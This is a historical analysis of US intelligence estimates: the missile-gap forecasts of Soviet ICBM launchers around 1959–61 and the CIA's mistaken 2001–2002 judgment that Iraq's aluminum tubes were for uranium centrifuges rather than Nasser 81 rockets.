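Inlow's figure of half a million men looks too high. The June 1961 estimate said that a launch complex needed construction teams of hundreds of men, so 500 launchers would have required tens of thousands at the sites. Inlow was counting a wider support effort, and he drew on American practice, which the Soviets did not have to follow. But his conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, because even 50,000 men with their special trains and equipment should have left traces.

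### Missing evidence and missing coverage

The Air Force said that the missiles were there and the agencies had not looked in the right places. This was partly fair. The U-2s had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and at the height of the argument President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 before it could reach two of the suspected sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights ended for good. Both turned out to be ICBM complexes. In 1961 analysts also found what looked like complexes at Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, which nobody had suspected.

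The Soviets worked hard to hide the program. They moved missile equipment at night, harassed or rerouted foreign travelers, and gave missile troops false postal addresses so their telegrams would not reveal where they were stationed.

But the failure to confirm any launch sites was still some evidence that the Soviet force was small, as a rough calculation shows. The drafters in 1961 thought that a typical complex had four or six launchers and took 18 to 24 months to build. At six launchers each, a force of 140 launchers in mid-1961 needed about 23 complexes, and the Soviets would have had to start nearly all of them by the beginning of 1960. Suppose that American intelligence had only a one in ten chance of confirming any particular complex by that spring. Its chance of missing all 23 would have been about 9 percent (0.9²³), compared with 90 percent if there was only one complex to find.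 The failure to confirm a site was therefore about ten times as probable with a tiny force as with the forecast one.

That calculation treats each complex as a separate chance of detection. If the same secrecy or lack of photographs defeated the search everywhere, the search's failure was much weaker evidence. The reply about coverage was therefore strongest for the launch sites, which only overhead photographs were likely to confirm. It was weaker for workers, rail traffic, troop training and factories, which the agencies could learn about in several other ways.

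The Army's intelligence chief wrote in a footnote to NIE 11-8-60 that much of the direct evidence consisted of signs that things were not happening. He argued that his colleagues overestimated because they dismissed this evidence as insufficient. His Air Force counterpart took the opposite view in June 1961. He counted six areas with what he considered reasonably good evidence and about 20 more under study. If some of these proved to be mistakes, he wrote, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", so ruling out areas gave him no reason to lower his estimate.

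### What the Soviets could build and what they meant to build

In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap. He explained that the agencies had switched from estimating what the Soviets could build to estimating what they intended to build. This sounded to many senators like a trick to make the problem go away. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a hearing with Dulles on 29 January, said he wanted to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles repeatedly answered that the figures had changed partly because the evidence had improved, but the senators were not convinced.

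There is good reason to estimate what a rival could build, because its leaders can change their minds in a week and defenses take years to prepare. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, made this case in June 1961. He argued that an estimate should include the largest force the evidence could not rule out, which he thought was 200 launchers. He had checked that the Soviets could have reached 200 without starting any site implausibly early or building one implausibly fast. He also said that half that number was more likely.

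An estimate of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build reflects the Soviet economy and the gaps in American intelligence coverage, but it gives almost no information about the missile program itself. Every agency agreed, correctly, that Soviet industry could build hundreds of ICBMs, yet the Soviet Union had only four launchers. Speeches that repeat such estimates tend to drop the "could" and present possible missiles as existing ones.

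Estimating Soviet intentions was a better idea, but the agencies had little evidence to do it with. In NIE 11-8-59, they tried to calculate what Soviet planners would want. They estimated that 400 to 500 launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviets a very high assurance of severely damaging the bases of the US Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force. But building that many would have required a crash program, which the agencies saw no sign of, and some American forces would still have survived to hit back. So they judged that the Soviets would settle for fewer. Major General James Walsh, the Air Force's intelligence chief, also reasoned from Soviet aims, but he believed the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and so estimated 640 launchers by mid-1963.

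By August 1960 the drafters had given up on the method. They wrote that small changes in the assumptions altered the results too much for the method to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals.

The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few SS-6 missiles, because the SS-6 was too cumbersome, and to keep developing its successors. The leaders may have wanted several hundred ICBMs all along, as the agencies believed, but they were willing to wait for a better one. An analyst could therefore have been right about their ambitions and still have greatly overestimated how many missiles they would have in 1961.

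### Three programs and thirty-six footnotes

After the Senate hearing an angry Dulles ordered his staff to go through everything again. About 30 analysts under Proctor and Inlow worked full time on Soviet missiles from April 1960. The result, NIE 11-8-60, was an estimate in which the agencies could not agree on a forecast, so it offered three "illustrative programs", and each agency chose the one it preferred:

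- Program A reached 400 launchers by mid-1963. Dulles thought it the closest to the truth.
- Program B reached 700. This was the Air Force's choice.
- Program C reached 200. The Army and the Navy chose it.

The State Department, the Joint Staff and the Defense Secretary's assistant for special operations put their estimates between A and B. The actual number was 91, so program C was about twice that, A more than four times and B nearly eight times. Dulles's 400 was the midpoint of February's range of 350 to 450, so his figure for 1963 had not changed after six months of searching that found no factory and no confirmed operational site.

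The agencies added 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the military services. A large Soviet missile force would give American bombers and missiles more targets and make losses among them more likely, so high estimates helped the Air Force ask for more of both. Kaplan describes SAC intelligence officers giving briefings on Soviet ICBMs hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

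Low estimates of the Soviet missile force suited the Army and the Navy, as low estimates had in the bomber dispute, and the Navy was now developing its own missile submarine, the Polaris. Many officials therefore discounted the two services' figures. According to Kaplan, the Navy's figures had even less credibility because the head of its intelligence office had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

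Yet the Army and the Navy came closest, though only late. In February 1960 they still expected about 140 launchers for mid-1961. (Kaplan gives their figure in that estimate as 50, but his figures for them seem to belong to program C, six months later.) In NIE 11-8-61, produced in June 1961, they put the number at "a few". The table compares the rival forecasts in that estimate with the outcome.

| Date | Majority | State | Army and Navy | Air Force | Actual launchers |
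|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 50–100 | 75–125 | "A few" | At least 120 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 50–100 | 300 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 200–450 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |

Their argument was better than their motives. They pointed out that the SS-6 was about twice the size of the Atlas, could not store its fuel, and depended on railways, so building a launch site would be a huge project that American intelligence should have noticed. They also knew that in other missile programs the Soviets had built a trial launch site at the test range before the sites in the field, or at the latest alongside them. No trial site for the ICBM appeared until 1960, and it was probably not ready until the end of that year, so any large deployment before then would have broken the pattern.

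Agencies' interests don't fully explain the high estimates. The State Department had no missiles to buy and so no stake in the answer, but its forecasts were higher than the majority's because its analysts assumed that the Soviets were in a hurry to build missiles.

### How the number came down

In August 1960 a satellite from the Corona program returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. Bird and Bird write that the program's first fully successful flight produced more usable film than all 24 U-2 flights over the country combined. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, and they did not show an ICBM site until a flight in December. By the summer of 1961 better photographs had revealed two complexes under construction and shown that many of the suspected sites contained no missiles.

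Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who had made contact with the CIA and the British in 1960, told the CIA much the same thing. In a report of 16 May 1961, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a tremendous ICBM force that hardly existed, though he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. His word alone could not settle the matter, and NIE 11-8-61, which the agencies approved three weeks later, mentions what appears to be his report only in a footnote.

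Analysts also came to understand that the SS-6 had two uses. They had expected the Soviets to deploy it widely as a missile, and their strongest evidence was that the Soviets kept testing it. But the same rocket also launched Soviet satellites for years, so a factory could have good reasons to make it even if there were no missile sites to send it to.

In October 1960 a new ICBM, the SS-7, exploded at Tyuratam and killed many people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow announced that he had died in an air crash. The CIA took months to piece together what had happened from an unusual number of flights into the area, agents' reports and later launches. The SS-7 was smaller than the SS-6 and used storable fuel. Once analysts knew it was coming, they could see why the Soviets might not build many SS-6s.

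The agencies issued a new estimate on 21 September 1961, only three months after the last one. CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), or NIE 11-8/1-61, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. That was still too high, though the low end included launchers at the test range, which the Soviets could have used in an emergency. By then the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be.

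They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual figure was 91. This time they had begun with places where the Soviets were building. For the high end they allowed for eight complexes under construction and four more to start by the end of the year, with eight launchers each, on top of 25 launchers already in service:

(8 + 4) × 8 + 25 = 121

The low end allowed for six complexes, two more to start, and ten launchers in service:

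(6 + 2) × 8 + 10 = 74

The agencies had photographed only a few of these complexes, so some were guesses. But the guesses started from a short list of real building sites, and construction time limited how many more the Soviets could finish by 1963, so the drafters no longer needed to know what any factory was making.

The Air Force dissented again. Its chief thought the Soviets had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 in mid-1963. The Soviet missile effort was large, but most of it was aimed at Europe. The same estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of NATO targets.

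### The election and the American build-up

This came too late for the presidential election of November 1960, in which John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap. Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* quotes him as saying, "We are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival". An official recalls in NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that the press was crediting the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers and the United States with none.

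Most of the people who claimed there was a missile gap had seen only part of the evidence. According to Kaplan, Symington and the other Senate Democrats relied on the Air Force's figures and did not know how far the agencies disagreed. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force research contractor, did not know either, because the CIA stopped sending the national estimates to contractors after 1958. The analysts had read forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles. To avoid overstating the threat, they tested whether American bombers would survive an attack by only 150 or 250. They did not know that some agencies expected 50.

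Kennedy's own Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, cast doubt on the gap, as Gates had done a year earlier. On Kennedy's seventeenth day as president, the *New York Times* reported that a defense study had found "no evidence" of one. McNamara had talked to reporters at a background briefing that Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* calls well-intentioned, and Kennedy was furious. That June, most of the intelligence agencies still believed the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. Even that would hardly have been a gap, since the United States had planned on 65 Atlas missiles for 1961. In the spring of 1963, Kennedy was still asking his national security adviser for a study of how the belief in a gap had arisen.

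Historians dispute how much the false alarm added to the American missile force. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programs at once. The Air Force also dispersed its bombers to more bases and kept some in the air because it feared for their safety on the ground. But the Soviet ICBM test and satellites would have alarmed Americans even without a forecast of 500 missiles, and the Atlas missile was already in development. Eisenhower, who had asked his staff to find out what became of the bomber gap, resisted much of the pressure for more missiles.

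Kennedy's government kept expanding the force without needing the gap as a reason. A paper by Murrow (1961), the broadcaster who ran the government's information agency, calls the missile gap a matter of "limited significance" given America's overall superiority, and says one aim of further arms was to widen that lead. If this was the true motive, the build-up might have gone ahead even with an accurate estimate. That aim may also have been a new justification for a promise Kennedy had made to voters while he still believed the United States was behind.

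## Why were rocket tubes taken for centrifuge parts?

In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of tubes made of a very strong aluminum alloy. On 10 April the CIA told officials that such tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". Specialists at the Department of Energy (DOE) disagreed the next day, and within a month they had found an Iraqi rocket that used the same kind of tube. Yet in October 2002 most of the agencies called Iraq's efforts to buy the tubes "compelling evidence" that the country was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Iraq had no such program, and it almost certainly wanted the tubes for the rocket.

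Analysts could handle and measure Iraq's aluminum tubes, whereas those who overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles had to guess at factories they could not see. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, later examined what went wrong. In *Case Study* (2005), the chapter on Iraq in its report, the commission called the purpose of the tubes a largely technical question and said that the agencies knew or could have learned the critical facts.

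### What a centrifuge needs

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238. A bomb needs a higher share of uranium-235, which is slightly lighter, and raising that share is called enrichment. MID's *Iraq* (2001), a declassified supplement to the Defense Intelligence Agency's Military Intelligence Digest, explains how a gas centrifuge does this. Operators feed a gas, uranium hexafluoride, into a tube that spins at high speed inside a casing. The spin pushes the heavier molecules closer to the wall, so the gas nearer the middle contains slightly more uranium-235.

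The spinning tube in a centrifuge is called the rotor. It has to turn tens of thousands of times a minute for years without breaking or wobbling, which is why countries control exports of strong tubes. Each centrifuge enriches only a little uranium, so engineers connect thousands of them with pipes in an arrangement called a cascade.

Iraq began working on centrifuges in the late 1980s. It started with an aluminum rotor based on a design by the American physicist Jesse Beams, but the machine vibrated badly and its seals leaked. In 1989 Iraq dropped the design and, with help from German engineers, turned to rotors of special steel and carbon fiber. One carbon fiber machine was running when the 1991 Gulf War ended the work.

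### The order from Baghdad

David Albright, a weapons analyst who had worked with the UN's nuclear inspectors in the 1990s, interviewed the middlemen in the tube deal. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) reports that Iraq's military procurement organization gave a Baghdad trader about $900,000 for 60,000 tubes, or $15 each. The trader used a company in Jordan, and an Australian supplier placed the order with a mill in southern China. The supplier said his staff had found the request on an aluminum industry website. The mill had made only about 2,000 tubes when the United States objected. Jordan seized them in the summer of 2001, and American analysts obtained samples.

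Each tube was 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with a wall 3.3 millimeters thick. The alloy was 7075-T6, where 7075 identifies the composition and T6 the heat treatment. Iraq also wanted the mill to anodize the tubes, which would give them a thin protective coating.

UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes outside UN supervision, so the United States had good grounds for stopping the shipment even if the tubes were for rockets. But the CIA also thought the tubes showed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program, a possibility that had worried it since inspectors left in 1998. As late as December 2000, the intelligence agencies had seen no sign of major steps to revive the program. According to Albright, some CIA officials regarded the tubes as the first physical proof.

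### Rotor or rocket motor?

The CIA and the DIA thought the alloy was stronger and more expensive than a rocket needed. Pentagon rocket designers told the Senate Intelligence Committee, which published its investigation in July 2004, that this was wrong. High-strength aluminum was the usual material for cheap rockets around the world, and more than a dozen countries used this alloy. DOE estimated that a centrifuge rotor made of the alloy, 7075-T6, would perform about half as well as one made of the materials Iraq had used before the war. The CIA's first paper on the tubes had also called aluminum centrifuges inefficient.

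Whether the tubes were wide enough was less clear. They were about half as wide as the rotor of the machine Iraq had tested in 1990, and DOE thought them only marginally wide enough to be practical. At the CIA's request, Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the tubes and found that a centrifuge of that width could enrich uranium, but not well. Iraq's 1990 machine could do four to five times as much. The CIA pointed to a laboratory machine built around 1960 by Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had helped develop the Soviet centrifuge. Its rotor had an inner diameter of 74.2 millimeters, close to the tubes' 74.4.

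The tube wall seemed too thick for either a rocket or a centrifuge rotor. Army analysts thought it about twice as thick as that of any small rocket they knew, and DOE thought it more than three times too thick for a rotor. A wall that thick would triple the rotor's weight and the energy of its spin, and Iraq would have to redesign the supports. The CIA replied that the Beams rotor had a wall of about 3.2 millimeters, and that Zippe's published report could be read as allowing 2.8. DOE's analysts contacted Zippe, who said his walls had never been thicker than 1 millimeter.

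The CIA could therefore match the tubes to centrifuge designs only by taking the diameter from Zippe's machine and the length and wall thickness from Beams's. Nobody had built a centrifuge that combined those dimensions. When the agencies met in September 2002 to settle the text of the estimate, DOE's analysts asked which design Iraq was supposed to be following. The CIA's analyst answered that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate.

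The CIA had one good argument that Iraq would use an old design. It reasoned that Iraq would build what it could, and an aluminum machine was the only kind it had made without much foreign help. The German engineers had gone and sanctions were in force. DOE answered that nobody had ever enriched uranium in a cascade of Beams machines, and that the Iraqis had full drawings for the carbon fiber machine. After the invasion Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge program, gave the Americans about 200 design drawings he had hidden since 1991. He told Albright that he would never have chosen aluminum rotors. Obeidi had a reason to please the Americans, because he wanted their help to leave Iraq, but the drawings were real.

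The CIA relied increasingly on tolerances, the limits on how far a dimension may differ from the specified figure. Iraq wanted the wall to be accurate to a tenth of a millimeter, and the Army's analysts called this excessive for a rocket, although the American Mark 66 rocket has a similar tolerance. Pentagon engineers agreed that Iraq was asking for more precision than it needed, but said the tubes would make perfectly good rockets. They and DOE's analysts explained that inexperienced engineers who copy someone else's design often demand too much precision because they do not know which dimensions matter.

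The tolerances were too loose for a centrifuge. DOE judged several of them to be two to five times looser than it would expect for a rotor. Iraq would also have had to machine the tube walls down to about a millimeter to make a good rotor, and the machining would have destroyed the finish and precision it had paid for. The CIA's centrifuge analyst told the Senate committee that almost every country Iraq approached had said it could not make such tubes. When the committee asked for the evidence, he supplied six reports, only one of which described a company refusing because it could not make them.

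The estimate also cited the price Iraqi agents had agreed to pay, up to $17.50 a tube, which the drafters took as a sign of a project of national importance. Most reports put the price at $15 or $16, and one deal was as low as $10. An American manufacturer quoted a DOE analyst $19.27 for a tube without the tight tolerances.

The tubes' anodized coating and Iraq's tests were better evidence for rockets than for centrifuges. The DIA paper said anodizing would protect a rotor from corrosive uranium gas. The Department of Energy's *Iraq*, a declassified note of 13 September 2002, says that bare aluminum resists the gas anyway and that a coating could cause problems in a centrifuge. Anodizing was common in missile construction. Iraq had also tested tubes under internal pressure, which is a normal test for a rocket motor casing because the casing has to contain burning fuel. Centrifuge builders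 normally test a rotor by spinning it.

### Enough tubes for a hundred thousand machines

A centrifuge built from these tubes would have been so weak that Iraq would have needed a vast number of them. The commission gives these figures:

- One bomb's worth of uranium a year: 10,000 to 14,000 machines
- Machines that the tubes Iraq was seeking could supply: 100,000 to 150,000
- Output of that many machines: 170 to 260 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, or enough for eight to ten bombs

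Each machine would produce about 1.7 grams a year. DOE counted 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so making one bomb a year would take about 14,500 machines, close to the top of the commission's range. The CIA's estimate was similar, at 25,000 machines for two bombs a year. The 60,000 tubes in the original order could supply more than 60,000 machines because a rotor of this type would be much shorter than the 900-millimeter tubes. Cutting each tube into two would give 120,000 rotors.

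No country trying to get its first bomb had ever run a plant on that scale. DOE knew of only two operators with more than 10,000 centrifuges, Russia and the European company Urenco. DOE calculated that even if Iraq could have made 20 good centrifuges a day, building 60,000 would have taken well over a decade.

The CIA answered that Iraq habitually bought too much and might expect to use only the best 10,000 to 20,000 tubes. This is plausible, but if Iraq would have ordered 60,000 tubes when it needed 15,000, the size of the order is weak evidence of what they were for.

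The Army's analysts argued that 60,000 tubes were too few for rockets, because Iraq could fire that many in less than a week of war. They had no estimate of how fast Iraq made rockets. It made about 50 a day, or roughly 10,000 a year, so the order would have lasted six years. Iraq had held 160,000 such tubes in 1989.

A centrifuge has many parts besides its tube. Albright calculates that 25,000 machines would have needed 50,000 end caps, 50,000 bearings and 25,000 outer casings, and Iraq would have had to import many of these or the materials to make them. The agencies had reports that Iraq was seeking magnets and balancing machines, which have many uses, but the Senate committee received no report of attempts to buy centrifuge parts in similar numbers. As with the missing Soviet launch sites, analysts should have asked why they could see only one part of such a large project.

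### The disputed spin tests

The estimate reported that a tube made to Iraq's specifications had spun successfully at 60,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The drafters acknowledged that this was only a rough indication. A rotor of this width would normally run at about 90,000 rpm.

In January 2003 the CIA reported that its contractors had spun the tubes at 90,000 rpm. Four of the five tests in the report had failed or stopped early, and the fifth had supposedly run for two hours. DOE objected, and in May, after the invasion, the CIA issued a correction. The contractors had in fact run 31 tests. Only one sample had reached 90,000 rpm without visible deformation, and it had spun for 65 minutes. Three others went faster, but vibration deformed them.

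The CIA concluded that the tubes were strong enough for 90,000 rpm, and DOE concluded that they were not. DOE said that a rotor that has to run at 90,000 rpm for years should survive about 20 percent more in a test, or 108,000 rpm. The few tubes that the contractors had properly tested to destruction failed between 96,000 and 100,100 rpm. A DOE analyst compared the CIA's claim to revving a car's engine briefly and concluding that the car could cross the country at that speed.

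These tests could not have settled the argument even if the contractors had run them well, because every agency already agreed from basic engineering calculations that good tubes of this alloy could spin fast enough to enrich uranium. The agencies disagreed about whether Iraq intended to use them that way. The CIA's centrifuge analyst told the Senate committee that he had not consulted DOE because the CIA was paying, and that the CIA was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

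### The rocket that matched

In 1996 Iraq told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, that it had more than 66,000 aluminum tubes at a factory called Nasser and that they were for the Nasser 81, an artillery rocket fired from a multi-barrel launcher. The table compares those tubes with the ones Iraq tried to buy in 2001 and the two centrifuge rotors that the CIA cited, using dimensions from the Senate committee.

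| | Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | Tubes declared for the Nasser 81 | Zippe rotor (closest version) | Beams rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | About 900 mm |
| Outside diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm |
| Wall | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.175 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminum | 7075-T6 aluminum | A different aluminum alloy | A different aluminum alloy |

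The new tubes had a different coating and tighter tolerances, but the alloy and every dimension were the same as in the old ones. The factory was already making rockets with the old tubes, so an order for nearly identical ones hardly needed a new explanation.

DOE reported the connection to the rocket on 9 May 2001 and published the full dimensions that August. The CIA's chart for the October 2002 estimate compared the tubes with three centrifuges but not with the rocket. The estimate did mention, in a text box about why the tubes were unsuitable for rockets, that inspectors had found tubes of "apparently similar dimensions".

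That text box came from the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons. They had judged the tubes poor material for rockets, and their support made the CIA more confident in its view. But the commission found that the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. They said they had no access to the inspectors' information and had never received DOE's papers. One had heard of DOE's position only from the CIA and the DIA, which strongly opposed it. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, the center compared the tubes with two American rockets. Both rockets were narrower and had thinner walls, so the comparison showed only that Iraq was not copying an American rocket.

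Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket was a copy of an Italian rocket, the Medusa, which Iraq had bought in the 1980s and later taken apart to measure. The Medusa's tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as the tubes Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA and the DIA knew that Iraq had probably copied the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting its exact specifications. The CIA rejected the idea in early September 2002, weeks before the estimate. According to the commission, it considered the information unnecessary because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The CIA's centrifuge analyst gave the Senate committee a different account, saying he had asked the foreign government for the specifications twice and received nothing. The CIA did not have them until well after the invasion.

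The agency did seek some outside advice. According to a defense of its conduct reproduced by National Review, the agency brought in a "red team" of highly experienced experts to test the theory. If these were the contractors whom the Senate committee interviewed, the test was weak. Those contractors received a stack of papers from the CIA on 16 September 2002 and delivered their conclusions the next day, without discussing the data with DOE or the Army's analysts.

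### From "could" to "meant to"

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into centrifuge rotors. In briefings, the CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes' most likely use, but it also stressed that they agreed on this possibility. The commission found that this agreement led many analysts at the CIA and the DIA to treat the tubes as evidence that Iraq was restarting its program.

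Iraq could have used the tubes in a centrifuge, but that is weak evidence that it planned to. By the same reasoning, Iraq's 1980s stock of tubes would also be evidence of a centrifuge program, since Albright notes that Iraq could have adapted many of those too. A DOE analyst remarked that with enough time and effort you could also turn a Yugo, a famously bad small car, into a Cadillac. To show intent, the CIA also needed to show that the tubes made no sense for rockets. It relied on the Army's analysts for that judgment, and they were wrong.

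Evidence that the tubes were for rockets should have undermined the analysts' argument, but they dismissed it as Iraqi deception. The Army's center called Iraq's rocket explanation "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA told senior officials much the same. They had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before 1991 and American analysts had badly underestimated it. Iraq's buyers also lied about this order. When the Australian supplier asked what the tubes were for, the Jordanian company's owner said that a firm in Canada would machine them into car parts.

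A buyer of rocket parts would also have lied about the order, because UN sanctions banned the tubes for either purpose. Iraq even used front companies to buy ordinary goods that it was allowed to have. The rocket explanation was probably not a cover story, since Iraq had given it to inspectors in 1996, years before placing the order, and had tens of thousands of tubes to support it.

Once the analysts counted both a confession and a denial as signs of a nuclear program, nothing Iraq could say would change their minds. Few outsiders could correct them. The CIA wrote at least nine more papers on the tubes between July 2001 and July 2002, but most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not read them. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told the Senate committee that he had not known about the dispute until mid-September 2002, nearly a year and a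 half after it began.

### The estimate and its two dissents

Senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate that September, and the drafters had only weeks to write it. They took most of the majority's text on the tubes from a recent CIA paper. The estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, concluded with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It said Iraq would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009.

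The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyzes satellite images sided with the CIA and the DIA on the tubes. DOE and the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, dissented. Albright criticizes this way of settling a technical question, because agencies that knew nothing about centrifuges outnumbered those that understood them. Tenet could have asked a standing committee of nuclear experts to examine the tubes, but an official told Albright that the committee never examined them.

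DOE was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. It relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, activity at suspect sites, efforts to keep nuclear scientists together, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. None of this evidence was strong. The magnets were probably for missiles, and the uranium story depended on documents from Niger that turned out to be forged. The official who oversaw the nuclear part of the estimate later said he had never fully understood DOE's logic.

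INR rejected both claims. It accepted DOE's technical judgment on the tubes and wrote that the other activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive nuclear effort. It refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb because it saw no program whose progress it could project. INR still believed that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to maintain the necessary skills and equipment. But it came closest to the truth, mainly because it did not treat several weak signs as strong evidence when taken together.

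The Senate committee later sided with INR. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr 2004), the committee found that the estimate's major judgments on Iraqi weapons were either overstated or not supported by the intelligence.

### What the inspectors and the Iraq Survey Group found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found the rocket factory making propellant and warheads, with about 13,000 finished rockets in stock. Many of the old tubes had corroded after years outdoors, and the Iraqis expected to run out of good ones within 12 to 18 months. This explained the new order and the request for a coating.

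The inspectors also looked into why the tolerances were so tight. An Iraqi engineer told them that the ministry had wanted a better rocket without major changes to the design. The other parts were already in stock, so he had tightened the specifications for the tubes, hoping to make the rocket more accurate and stop it from jamming in the launcher. The inspectors matched his requests to the ministry with changes in the orders sent to suppliers. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that his staff had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except copying rockets.

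After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country for weapons programs. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and that its ability to restart one had declined ever since, though Saddam remained interested in restarting it once sanctions ended. The group judged that the tubes were "best explained" by the rockets. It also found that Iraq already had 500 tons of aluminum shafts, 120 millimeters in diameter, imported before 1990. The shafts were wider than the tubes and would have suited a centrifuge better, but Iraq was using them as tooling to make rocket tubes.

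The group admitted that some facts raised the question of whether Iraq's rockets needed such high-quality tubes. Iraq had used less precise tubes in the same rocket before. In the months before the war, it accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories while still trying to buy better ones abroad. It had also considered making the rocket bodies out of steel.

According to the group, the head of Iraq's military industries demanded quick results, and engineers who feared blame for bad rockets tightened the specifications without studying the problem. Some also wanted to look effective. This account came partly from Iraqi officials after their defeat, so it is weaker evidence than the dimensions of the tubes. But unnecessarily good rocket tubes are much easier to explain than a centrifuge program with no workable design and hardly any other parts.

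By March 2005 the CIA's analysts agreed that the tubes had most likely been for rockets. The agency had still not published a reassessment.

### Whether politics shaped the judgment

The commission blamed poor analysis and scarce intelligence. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' assessments, and reported that every analyst it asked denied altering a judgment because of pressure. President George W. Bush had asked the commission to explain how the agencies could have been so wrong, but its mandate did not cover how he and other policymakers had used the intelligence, so its finding does not clear them of exaggerating it.

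Critics also doubt that the two questions can be separated. Before the commission existed, Albright pointed out that senior officials had publicly said the tubes were for centrifuges while the agencies were still working on their estimate. He asked whether some agencies had simply sided with the administration. Government experts told him that their superiors expected them to keep quiet about their doubts.

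The commission's report contains evidence for a milder version of this criticism, that analysts can tell which conclusion will be unwelcome without being given an order. DOE's representative in the discussions of the estimate insisted that nobody had pressed his department to accept that Iraq was restarting its program. But he also admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

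But politics cannot explain how the mistake began, because the CIA reached its view in April 2001, well before the attacks of 11 September and the public campaign for war. The political climate may have made the view harder to abandon, and certainly brought it to a much larger audience.

### The public case for war

On 8 September 2002 the *New York Times* reported that Iraq was seeking tubes which officials believed were for centrifuges. That day Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that they were "really only suited for nuclear weapons programs". Vice President Dick Cheney also cited them, and Bush mentioned them in his speech to the UN four days later. None of the agencies' technical findings justified the word "only". The British government was more careful and acknowledged, in a dossier published that month, that no definitive intelligence linked the tubes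 to a nuclear program.

Secretary of State Colin Powell gave the fullest public argument to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. He acknowledged that experts disagreed, but said that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Most of the agencies did think so, but according to Albright, almost all the centrifuge specialists who had studied the case thought the opposite. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* also notes that experts from three national laboratories had reviewed the CIA's analysis and disagreed with it. Powell also asked why Iraq would keep refining a tube that, if it was for a rocket, would soon be blown to pieces. Inspectors had told him in December about findings that cast serious doubt on the CIA's claim.

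The tubes were central to the nuclear part of the case for war, but that does not mean they caused the war. The administration also accused Iraq of having chemical and biological weapons, and the estimate supported those claims with more confidence than the nuclear one. Albright argues that officials emphasized the nuclear threat because they needed to win over Congress and the public. If he is right, the tubes helped officials win support for the war, and identifying them correctly might have changed the argument without preventing the war.

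## When have factories and purchases given the right answer, or too low a one?

Historians and congressional committees have studied the bomber gap, the missile gap and the aluminum tubes closely because the estimates were wrong. Correct estimates get less attention, so any list of well-known cases will contain too many failures. If US agencies made 300 estimates of this kind and got only these three badly wrong, factories and purchases are excellent evidence, but if they made only six, half of their estimates were bad.

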